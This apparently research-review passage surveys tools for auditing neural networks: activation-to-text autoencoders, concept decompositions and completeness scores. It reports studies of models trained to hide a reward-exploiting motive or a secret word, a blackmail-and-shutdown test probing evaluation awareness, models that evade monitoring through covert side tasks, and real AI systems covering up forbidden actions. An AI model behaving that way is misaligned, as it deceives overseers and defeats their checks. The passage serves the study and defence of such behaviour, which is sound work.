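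The same text was much better for identifying which conversation it came from, as expected from the identification argument. But a linear probe on Qwen's activations scored only 17% at telling true accounts from altered ones, little better than the text. Much of the missing information may therefore never have reached the activation, which is consistent with Dingeto's results. Denamganaï also swapped the two NLAs' reconstructors to look for private codes. The swap made no difference to this task for Qwen. Gemma's own reconstructor did better than the swapped one on the original wording of the accounts, but not after Denamganaï reworded them.

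### A hint that the text leaves out

All of these studies used language models reading text, and none directly tested whether a description would include a planted visual cue, such as a background or texture. The closest test is Denamganaï's experiment with misleading hints, which resemble shortcuts because a model can follow them to an answer without solving the problem.

The two models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Some prompts included a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a tag giving the supposed answer. If a model chose B without the hint and D with a hint pointing to D, the hint caused the answer. For comparison, Denamganaï also gave hints that pointed to the answer the model would have chosen anyway. The two kinds of prompt look alike, so distinguishing them requires the model's answer without the hint.

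Linear probes could partly separate the two cases using the activation just before the answer. On a general-knowledge test, their AUC was 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma. Some of this separation could have come from information about which answers were correct, because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong one. To rule this out, Denamganaï kept only the questions that Qwen got wrong without a hint, and the AUC was 0.84, though with a wide margin of error.

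None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and that an answer was due. Methods that tried to infer the hint's influence from the descriptions scored at most 8% on the scale above. Bazzani and Mossing had suggested that activations might hold little information of this kind. The probes found some here, so at least part of the failure was that the descriptions left out information present in the activations.

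The result comes from one token position, and what the descriptions mention depends on the position. Torrielli and colleagues generated descriptions for every token in four collections of transcripts that contained an attack or a concealment. In three of them, only 1–30% of the descriptions were about the threat. In the collection where attackers had inserted instructions into other text, descriptions of tokens inside the inserted part were 13 to 66 times as likely to be about the attack as those outside it. The NLAs' descriptions might have mentioned the hint at the tokens where it appeared. An auditor would then learn that the hint was in the prompt, which they could see by reading the prompt, but not that it had changed the answer.

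### Whether the text adds anything to the prompt

A description that only summarises the prompt could still score well, because much of an activation depends on the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues (2025) examined tests of earlier verbalizers. As Denamganaï recounts, they found that a system could pass those tests by reading the input text, with no access to the activations. They also found that verbalizers often reported facts they knew themselves, which the model under study might not know. The same doubt applies to an NLA's verbalizer, since it starts as a copy of the model under study and shares most of its knowledge.

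Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their tests. They use the tests to compare NLAs with one another and don't claim that the tests show an advantage over reading the prompt. Denamganaï describes work by Anurin, who found that the released NLAs act largely as summarisers. A reconstructor for one model could use descriptions written for another model's activations, but this lost the equivalent of 20–60% of the gains from reinforcement learning.

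Blank and colleagues, whose work Denamganaï also summarises, report results more favourable to NLAs. They checked whether the NLA text included intermediate steps that a model has to work out. For example, to complete a sentence about the chemical symbol for element 26 with "Fe", the model presumably needs the idea of iron, which neither the prompt nor the answer names. The NLA text often included such steps, but it also nearly always contained at least one claim that the context contradicted. The presence of these steps doesn't show that the text came from the activation, since a good reader can work out "iron" from the prompt.

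Text descriptions of activations can include information that isn't in the input text, and the best evidence comes from an experiment by Torrielli and colleagues. They used copies of four language models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They gave the copies the same prompts, none of which contained any of the three words, and ran the released verbalizers on the shared part of the text. The verbalizers had trained only on the original models, so they couldn't have learned the secret words in training. The descriptions still included the right word at 12–25% of positions, and one of the wrong words at 2.8% at most. Because the input was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

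Verbalizers can therefore convey information that isn't in the prompt, contrary to the strongest reading of Li and colleagues' paper. But the secret word was central to what each copy had learned to do, and a single mention across many positions was enough to reveal it. Detecting a weak shortcut that affects a few answers would be a much harder test.

### Information that may not go into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that models hold some information in a form they can't express in language. For example, a model might be unable to describe a backdoor, a hidden trigger trained into it to change its behaviour, even though other methods can detect the trigger. The researchers call this concern speculative and say it hadn't been a barrier in their own audits, but they aren't sure that an NLA would find such information.

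Dingeto found more direct evidence that information is lost during writing. Using the small language model Pythia-160M, Dingeto redesigned the verbalizer to preserve more of the activation, then checked the verbalizer's internal state just before it began to write. A classifier could read the chosen words from that state with a score of about 0.8, but only 56–63% of the words the verbalizer then wrote were correct. Neither a larger verbalizer nor directly rewarding true statements closed the gap.

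The verbalizer's internal state contained the information, but its description left it out. Yet the information consisted of ordinary English words, which are about the easiest thing to put into English. A slight blur, an uneven colour cast or the grain of a photograph would need a longer and vaguer phrase, and would have to compete for space with everything that is easier to name. If an NLA for an image model behaves the same way, it could omit a texture that both the activation and the verbalizer's internal state contain, and an auditor would need a probe to find out.

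## What audits of language models caught and missed

An auditor can use a description that invents details and leaves most things out, as long as it contains the one fact that explains a model's strange behaviour. Anthropic has tried NLAs on its own models before release and on a model trained to have a hidden motive. Other researchers have tried them on smaller models with planted flaws.

### English prompts and Russian answers

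Early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on five transcripts, one for each language, and searched its output for references to languages. The output mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model started writing in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. An NLA that named languages at random would not produce this pattern.

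In the Russian transcript, the NLA text referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word does not seem to explain the reply. The NLA text suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to the training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

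A model trained on such examples can learn to guess the original language from traces that survive translation. Those traces are a shortcut feature because they predict the language of the reply in the faulty data but not in ordinary use. They are so faint that a person reading the prompts would probably miss them.

The NLA text described the model's conclusion more clearly than the cues behind it. Whether the next words will be in Russian strongly affects what the model computes, so mentioning Russian probably helps the reconstruction a lot. The phrase that led the model to this conclusion is a much smaller detail. References to a foreign language often appeared before any plausible cue in the prompt, so finding the cue would require editing the prompt, as was done to rule out vodka.

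Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that they would probably not have thought of the right question to ask an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations, whereas the NLA didn't require one. But the researchers already knew something was wrong, because a Russian reply to an English prompt is hard to overlook. The case doesn't show that they would have found a similar shortcut with less obvious effects.

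In another test of Opus 4.6, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA text suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. A circuit diagram confirmed the early calculation, but also showed that the model used both numbers, relying more on its own. An NLA describes one activation at a time, so it can't show how the model combines information from different places.

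### A hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5

The hidden-motive test used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits the mistakes of *reward models*, which score a language model's replies during training. Researchers first trained the variant on documents about an invented Oxford University paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring replies lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the variant to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

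Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the variant. The agent could talk to the variant and, depending on the run, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the variant had learned of its habits as documented reward-model biases, rather than just list the habits.

Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the variant to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found text describing the addition as a known reward-model bias.

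The scoring may have helped the NLA a little. The researchers thought an earlier grading scheme gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to reward it. They then adjusted the scheme until it matched their own grades on 22 reports. The change makes sense if the question is what the model knows, but an NLA, unlike an SAE, can supply this kind of evidence in ready-made sentences.

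SAEs didn't reliably improve the results. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. The omission came from the SAE, because the SAE and the NLA were applied to the same layer, just before the middle of the model, and the NLA text did include the idea. The SAE probably missed it because of its training text. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools only on generic text, as an auditor would have to when the flaw is unknown.

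The NLA had a different advantage because it started as a copy of the flawed variant, which had already learned about the invented paper. Its text sometimes named the Oxford study, though some of those mentions may have come from the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than the activation. Even with this knowledge, NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Earlier researchers had also failed to find features for reward-model bias at later layers, so the omission is probably due to the choice of layer, where the activations may not contain the idea at all.

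Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also placed the NLAs they evaluated for three Claude models, including Haiku 3.5, two-thirds of the way through the model. An auditor with an NLA at that depth would have learned about some of the biases but missed the motive, much like an auditor with the SAE. The researchers knew to use an earlier layer because previous work had found a reward-model-bias feature there, but an auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have that guidance.

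The layer also mattered when the researchers tried to change a rhyme that a model had planned. They edited the NLA text to replace a rabbit with a mouse, then replaced the model's activation with one rebuilt from the edited text. This consistently changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5, where they used the layer at which earlier work had located the planning. The same swap did nothing in Opus 4.6, but adding just the difference made by the edit to the original activation worked about half the time.

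Even at the right layer, the NLA helped with only part of the audit. It didn't significantly increase the number of biases that agents found. It also didn't help agents that could search only the variant's pretraining text, which contained the invented documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mainly searched the data from later stages of training. The NLA did raise their success rate.

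### Fifty tokens from a long reply

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and researchers look at whether Claude blackmails him. The result is hard to interpret if Claude recognises that the story is a test (*evaluation awareness*). In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and didn't mention a test, but the NLA text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

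To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each and generated an NLA description for each token. A language model judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

This method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour in coding and 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, but less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the researchers treated 4% as a rough noise level. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never wrote that it was being tested.

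The blackmail test was the only one in which the model wrote about being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, so it allowed the best comparison between the NLA measurement and the model's written awareness. The NLA rate was lower than the written rate. In at least some transcripts, the model wrote down its suspicion but none of the 50 descriptions mentioned it.

Sampling could easily cause this. Suppose a response has 4,000 tokens, and only 40 of them, or 1%, would give a description that mentions a test. The chance that 50 random tokens miss all of them is about

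$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

If 5% of the tokens would reveal a suspicion, the chance of missing them all is about 8%. A brief suspicion is therefore much easier to miss than a persistent one, even if the NLA describes every activation accurately.

Sampling isn't the whole explanation, because even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Either the activations at those tokens and that layer didn't hold the suspicion, or they did and the descriptions left it out. The published comparison can't distinguish between these two causes, and sampling more tokens wouldn't fix either one.

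The compute needed to run an NLA limits how many tokens an auditor can sample. The NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 4,000-token response means generating about two million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than around ten thousand tokens of one transcript, and transcripts in real audits are often longer.

The NLA rate is still useful for comparisons. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards evaluation awareness, the rate rose on all six evaluations, and it fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tested. But the researchers warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model recognises a test 20% of the time, and that the rate would change if they sampled more tokens.

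### Secret words and bad advice

Researchers can look for a planted flaw more directly if they have the model from before the flaw was added. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's activation at the same token and gave the difference to a released verbalizer. For each of four open models, they used 20 versions trained to conceal a secret word. The prompts were neutral and never mentioned the words.

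The descriptions revealed most of the secret words, but their success depended heavily on which token they described. In three of the four models, the best tokens were formatting markers before the user's prompt. Tokens inside the prompt usually revealed a given word less than 30% of the time, even with four descriptions per activation, and tokens at the start of the assistant's turn were the least informative. In the Haiku 3.5 audit, by contrast, mentions of reward-model bias were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so an auditor can't rely on the tokens that worked best for one planted flaw to reveal the next.

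Descriptions at tokens that revealed the secret word tended not to mention that the model was hiding something. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that this is because the descriptions are short and the stronger concept crowds out the other. A similar trade-off appeared in Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers trained its verbalizer further, rewarding it for naming secret words. On altered models held out from training, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, but mentions of hints, secrets and the like fell by 9 percentage points on average and by 56 at one token. In Gemma-3-12B, such mentions became more common, but the share of descriptions that named the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10%.

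The researchers also tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. Such training can make a model behave badly in general. An agent tried to identify what each version had learned, and a judge graded its answer from 1 to 5. The table compares NLAs with an activation oracle, with the *Activation Difference Lens* (a set of simpler tools applied to the same differences), and with an agent that could only send prompts to both models. Each score is an average over five runs.

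| Training topic | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA did better than prompting alone but worse on average than the other two tools. Blasi Núñez and colleagues read its descriptions and found that most began by labelling the genre and format, for example as a blog-style article. Only some mentioned the training topic, and only in passing. The agent mistook the repeated labels for the main finding and usually left the bad behaviour out of its answer.

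So the text contained some of the evidence, but the agent reading it missed what mattered. Trusting claims that recur across tokens, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise, would have made this mistake more likely. Recurring claims are more often true, but a true claim about the format of a text may be useless to an auditor.

Reusing an NLA on an altered model can also cause omissions. On neutral prompts, the FVE of the NLA for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.08 lower on the secret-word versions than on the original model. On prompts about the secret-word game, the drop was 0.31, so the NLA did worst on the inputs where the new training mattered most. The drops were small or absent in the other three models, except for a version of Qwen with extensive further training on code, where the original NLA became unusable.

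### Why none of this gives a miss rate

If an audit finds $F$ flaws and misses $M$, its miss rate is

$$\frac{M}{F + M}$$

A case report describes some of the flaws that audits found ($F$) and none of those they missed ($M$). An audit that found three flaws has a miss rate of 25% if it missed one and 90% if it missed 27, but the report would look the same. Researchers also have more reason to publish a success than a case where reading the text revealed nothing.

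Many case reports start from behaviour that somebody has already noticed, as with the Russian replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly used NLAs to study why Opus 4.6 sometimes kept giving a wrong answer of 48 after repeatedly calculating the right one, 24. They already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers. These cases show that NLAs can help explain known faults, but NLAs would probably reveal unknown faults less often.

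When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know what an audit should find and can count how often it fails. The Haiku 3.5 agents with an NLA missed the motive in 85% to 88% of runs without training data. But that figure covers the whole audit, including the agent's choices. An agent might fail because the NLA text omitted the motive, because the agent never triggered a bias, or because it ran the NLA on the wrong tokens.

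The figure also applies only to flaws like the planted ones. The reward-model biases came from documents that described them in plain English and gave them a common name, and a secret word is even easier to put into text. A shortcut that a model picks up by accident, such as relying on traces of translation, usually has no name in the training data. Results on planted flaws may therefore understate how often NLAs miss accidental ones. The total also leaves out any flaws the model has besides the planted one.

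False alarms also complicate the count. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLA text often mentioned "book", and less often "song", for models whose secret was a different word. The apparent success on those two words is therefore weak evidence that the NLA text revealed the secret of the models that were hiding them.

### Monitoring models in use

By May 2026, Anthropic had used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but considered them too expensive for large-scale monitoring. By December, it was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

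Anthropic also uses its interpretability tools to check its safety tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with these tools reviewed the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or higher means the investigator's tools linked the awareness to something the model chose to do. 43% of transcripts scored in that range, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

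The 43% leaves out transcripts with scores from 2 to 5, where the evidence was weak or the awareness had no visible connection to the model's actions. It also leaves out any awareness the tools missed, because those transcripts would score 1, the same as transcripts with no awareness. According to cheema, Anthropic also gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to discount the safety results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

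Lindsey explains why the interpretability team has moved away from its original goal of fully understanding a network by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause and monitoring for misbehaviour that models don't put into words. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

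The need has also become more urgent. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so auditors who read only the written reasoning could miss more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, reports that it was among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Real incidents, including some in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, have added to the need because investigators want to know which details of the situation drove the model's decision.

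Text may describe some of those details better than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that a model can report only a small, privileged set of its representations, which sits on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If a shortcut works entirely within that automatic processing, a monitor that relies on verbal descriptions might show only the shortcut's result, as the NLA text did with the Russian replies.

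## How to audit the unexplained part

An auditor with a list of possible shortcuts can start by measuring how much of a layer the list accounts for. ICON decomposition, which Rane and colleagues released in August 2026, does this and reports the rest as an unexplained share. The usual alternative is a separate probe for each concept, which gives false alarms when concepts are correlated. If a brain-scan classifier relies on sex, for example, a probe for income may also succeed, even if the classifier ignores income.

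### How ICON divides up a layer

ICON needs pictures the network didn't train on, with labels for every concept on the list and for the outcome the network is supposed to predict. It rescales each concept and each coordinate of the activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so its shares aren't comparable with FVU, where coordinates with large values count for more.

The next step is *partial least squares*. Let $H$ hold the activations, one row per picture, and let $C'$ hold the concepts and the outcome. The method looks for a weighted sum of the coordinates and a weighted sum of the concepts that vary together as strongly as possible:

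$$\max_{u,v}\ \mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\ C'v), \qquad \|u\| = \|v\| = 1$$

Unlike PCA, partial least squares selects a direction only if the data vary along it and that variation matches something on the list. ICON subtracts what this direction and its match account for from both tables, finds the next pair, and stops when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

A pair usually mixes several correlated concepts, so ICON has to divide the credit among them. It ranks the concepts by their squared weights in the mixture and adds them to a regression in that order. Each concept gets credit only for variance that the earlier ones didn't explain.

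Suppose ink explains 50% of the variance in a pair's activation score, and the diagnosis has a correlation of 0.6 with ink and no other connection to the score. The diagnosis alone would then explain $0.6^2 \times 50\%$, or 18%, of the variance.

| How the credit is divided | Ink | Diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each measured separately | 50% | 18% | 68% |
| Ink first | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Diagnosis first | 32% | 18% | 50% |

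Measuring each concept separately counts the shared 18% twice. Entering the concepts into the regression in either order avoids this, and ICON would enter ink first because ink has the larger weight. But this ranking is a convention, since the regression alone can't show which of two correlated concepts the shared part belongs to. Rane and colleagues chose it to reduce false alarms, though it can attribute a weaker shortcut's effect to a stronger concept or to the outcome.

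After adding up the credit over all pairs, ICON reports a share $\mathrm{Imp}(c_k)$ for each concept and for the outcome, and an unexplained share $\sigma^2$:

$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

### Tests of ICON

Rane and colleagues first tried ICON on simple generated pictures, where they could work out how much of each layer's variance each concept caused. They trained 90 networks and drew the lists from 100 concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the pictures. Their error measure runs from 0 for a perfect attribution of variance to 1 for a completely wrong one. In the two hidden layers closest to the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. The best of these other methods were regression measures that also report shares of variance, so a difference in units doesn't explain the gap. At the output, one of the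 regression measures did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.15.

ICON's biggest advantage was in ignoring irrelevant concepts that were correlated with relevant ones. When that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance a linear probe gave the irrelevant concept grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON gave it grew by a factor of at most 1.2.

The researchers then added a microscope-lens artefact to between 0% and 90% of the melanomas in a set of skin images and trained a classifier on each version. At the output, the artefact's share of the variance that ICON could explain rose from about 0% to 43%. They also audited the classifier trained without the artefact on images where the artefact's correlation with melanoma was as high as 0.94. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% in the last two layers, while a probe gave it up to 12%.

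Early layers of the clean classifier encoded the artefact because it was visible in the pictures, but the artefact persisted to the output only in classifiers trained on it. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers instead of checking only one.

For brain scans, nobody knew the right answer in advance, so the researchers checked ICON's results with other tests. One network identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed more of the network's output to sex than to any other concept, and almost none to drinking after accounting for sex. A probe also attributed some of the output to drinking and several health measures. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so about two-thirds of the network's advantage over guessing had depended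 on that correlation.

Another network estimated people's ages from brain scans with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its output to age and under 1% to the 30 listed concepts combined. A probe ranked employment status highest after age, which makes sense if it was only detecting that retired people are older.

To test whether the network used a concept as a stand-in for age, the researchers drew pairs of test sets with the same spread of ages and removed the concept's correlation with age from one set in each pair. If the network relied on that correlation, it should do worse on that set. For the six concepts they could test, the error changed by less than 0.07 years on average, and none of the changes was significant. They couldn't build such a set for employment status because the youngest groups contained no retired people.

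The other check tested whether the network's estimate still tracked a concept after a regression had removed everything that age and the other selected concepts could predict. It did for the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, but not for employment status.

### Why a large unexplained share is only a warning

In the skin classifiers, the unexplained share was about 80% or more at every hidden layer. At the output, it was about 55% for the clean classifier and 42% for one trained with the artefact on 40% of melanomas. The classifier with the planted shortcut had the smaller share because the shortcut was on the list, so an auditor who ranked the two by unexplained share would have suspected the clean one.

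Even a large unexplained share doesn't show that a concept is missing from the list, because ICON can't distinguish missing concepts from listed ones that the network stores nonlinearly.

The brain-age network suggests that a large unexplained share can also be harmless or even useful. About 22% of the variance in its output was unexplained. Age accounted for nearly all the rest, so the unexplained part must be close to the brain-age gap, the difference between people's estimated and actual ages. Researchers hope this gap will turn out to be a sign of disease. The unexplained part may also contain an unlisted shortcut, and the percentage alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

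A small unexplained share can be misleading too, particularly with few pictures. A regression with 31 variables and 250 pictures will explain about 31/249, or 12%, of a random output by chance. The auditor can measure this chance level by shuffling the concept labels among the pictures and running ICON again. If the real labels explain much more than the shuffled ones but a large share is still unexplained, the next step is to add concepts and try a nonlinear method.

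### Completeness scores

An earlier approach measures how much of a network's accuracy a set of concepts can reproduce. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how strongly each part of an input matched each concept. They trained a small network to turn these scores back into an activation, which the rest of the original network then used to give an answer. The *completeness score* is

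$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the full network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

This is a form of splice test, except that the reconstruction aims for right answers instead of a small squared error.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the completeness score with a network that computes the parity of several independent bits. Completeness is 1 if the list includes every bit, but it falls to 0 if one is missing, because the other bits don't help predict the answer. If a layer holds only four such bits, a list of three explains 75% of the layer's variance but none of the network's ability to compute parity.

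One test used a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The four concepts found for this network had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests labelling more concepts if the completeness score is too low.

A high score doesn't mean that the concepts are legitimate. Yeh and colleagues found that one of the concepts in a network that classified animals was the texture of grass, which was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. A complete list of concepts has to include the background if the network relies on it.

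A list of concepts may score well on completeness even if the concepts mean nothing. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced named concepts with the same number of random directions, and a classifier trained on the results was nearly as accurate. If activations vary along only $m$ dimensions, $m$ or more random measurements are usually enough to reconstruct them, so the classifier can recover the original activation whether or not the directions mean anything. An auditor should therefore compare the completeness of a list with that of equally many random directions. If the random directions score 0.95, a score of 0.97 is little evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

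Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested whether concepts matched their names, using pictures of single objects that differed in shape, colour and texture. One classifier learned to identify the objects from the concept scores, and another applied the fixed rule that would be correct if the scores were accurate.

| Source of the concept labels | Learned classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels on pictures from the task | 100% | 100% |
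| The same labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on very different pictures | 100% | 21% |
| An object-detection model | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Random labelling errors did little harm because they mostly cancelled out, but consistent errors did not cancel out. For example, if a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the "boat" concept will partly mean water. The learned classifier compensated for these errors, so its accuracy did not reveal them. An auditor can check for them by labelling some of the task's own pictures by hand and comparing those labels with the concept scores.

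### Concept models with a side channel

A *concept bottleneck model* builds the list of concepts into the network. It predicts the concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The list rarely covers everything a task needs, so many versions add a side channel that carries unlabelled information to the output. The unexplained part is then a separate component that researchers can switch off.

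The order of training matters because a side channel trained together with the concept part can learn what the concepts could have captured. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a version that avoids this by training the concept part first, freezing it, and only then training a side channel to make up for what the concepts miss. Switching off the side channel then shows how well the concepts perform alone.

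Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how often this matters. They replaced the side channel's content with something that didn't depend on the input and counted how many answers stayed the same:

$$\text{SIS} = P(\text{answer with the side channel} = \text{answer without it})$$

Models trained only for accuracy relied substantially on the side channel, even when adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the listed concepts were sufficient. Heavy use of a side channel is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing. The side channel can also compensate for a final step that is too simple. For example, a linear layer can't compute whether exactly one of two concepts is present, so the side channel may supply the combinations the layer needs.

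Penalising models for changing their answers when the side channel was off made them rely more on concepts. In one model that judged whether celebrities were young, the penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and concepts such as grey hair replaced unlabelled numbers among the largest weights. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead switches the side channel off at random during training. Debot and Marra got smaller improvements from that method.

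Removing the side channel makes the explained share 100% by definition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that adds up known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual, which is the side channel. Without the residual, the concepts accounted for 100% of the layer the model used to predict the next word, but the model scored about 0.31 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, versus 0.36 with the residual. The researchers kept the residual because the 100% share didn't mean that the concepts had improved.

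Side channels also complicate tests in which an auditor changes a concept by hand. According to *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), existing methods don't carry such a change over to related information in the side channel. If an auditor sets "ink" to absent but the side channel still contains information about ink, the model's answer may not change, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

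All these scores need enough inputs. Debot and Marra give the example of an SIS of 60% on 1,000 inputs, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. The bound they cite actually gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.043$$

so the interval should run from about 56% to 64%. An interval as narrow as theirs would take about 4,600 inputs under the same bound.

### A worked audit

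All the numbers in this audit are invented. A network classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and an SAE summarises one of its later layers. The SAE has an average FVU of 20%, and the auditor wants to know whether the unexplained variance matters.

An average can hide a group of pictures that the SAE reconstructs badly, so the auditor sorts some pictures by the size of their residuals and looks at the middle of the ranking as well as the top. The pictures with the largest residuals show ducks in car parks, and those in the middle show ducks on grass and sparrows by lakes, with no cars. The common factor seems to be an unusual background, though the largest residuals alone would suggest that the SAE has trouble with cars.

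Any group chosen for its large residuals will have a high FVU, so the auditor can't confirm the idea on the same pictures. They take 3,000 new ones and group them by background before computing any residuals. The FVU is 14% on the 2,700 pictures with usual backgrounds and 74% on the other 300. If activations vary by the same amount in both groups, this matches the average:

$$0.9 \times 14\% + 0.1 \times 74\% = 20\%$$

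For comparison, the auditor draws random groups of 300 pictures, whose FVUs all fall between 18% and 22%. The difference between backgrounds is therefore not due to chance. But unusual pictures might be hard to reconstruct for other reasons, such as poor lighting, so the auditor next checks whether the residual contains the background.

The auditor trains three separate linear probes to tell water from land. The AUC is 0.97 for the probe on the activation, 0.61 on the reconstruction and 0.95 on the residual. The SAE's reconstruction has lost most of the background information that a linear probe can detect, and the residual contains it.

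The auditor trains the probes on pictures in which bird and background are independent, because if most of the waterbirds were on water, a probe could get a high score by recognising the bird. Probes trained on shuffled labels score about 0.50, which rules out a leak between the training and test pictures. A more flexible probe gets only 0.63 on the reconstruction, so the SAE probably hasn't just stored the background in a nonlinear form. If the residual had scored higher than the activation, the auditor should have checked how the probes were fitted before believing the result, since poor fitting misled the AI Safety Camp team in this way.

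The network may still ignore the background, so the auditor runs a splice test.

| Pictures | Number | Correct, original network | Correct with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 2,700 | 2,580 (95.6%) | 2,445 (90.6%) |
| Unusual background | 300 | 180 (60%) | 255 (85%) |
| All | 3,000 | 2,760 (92%) | 2,700 (90%) |

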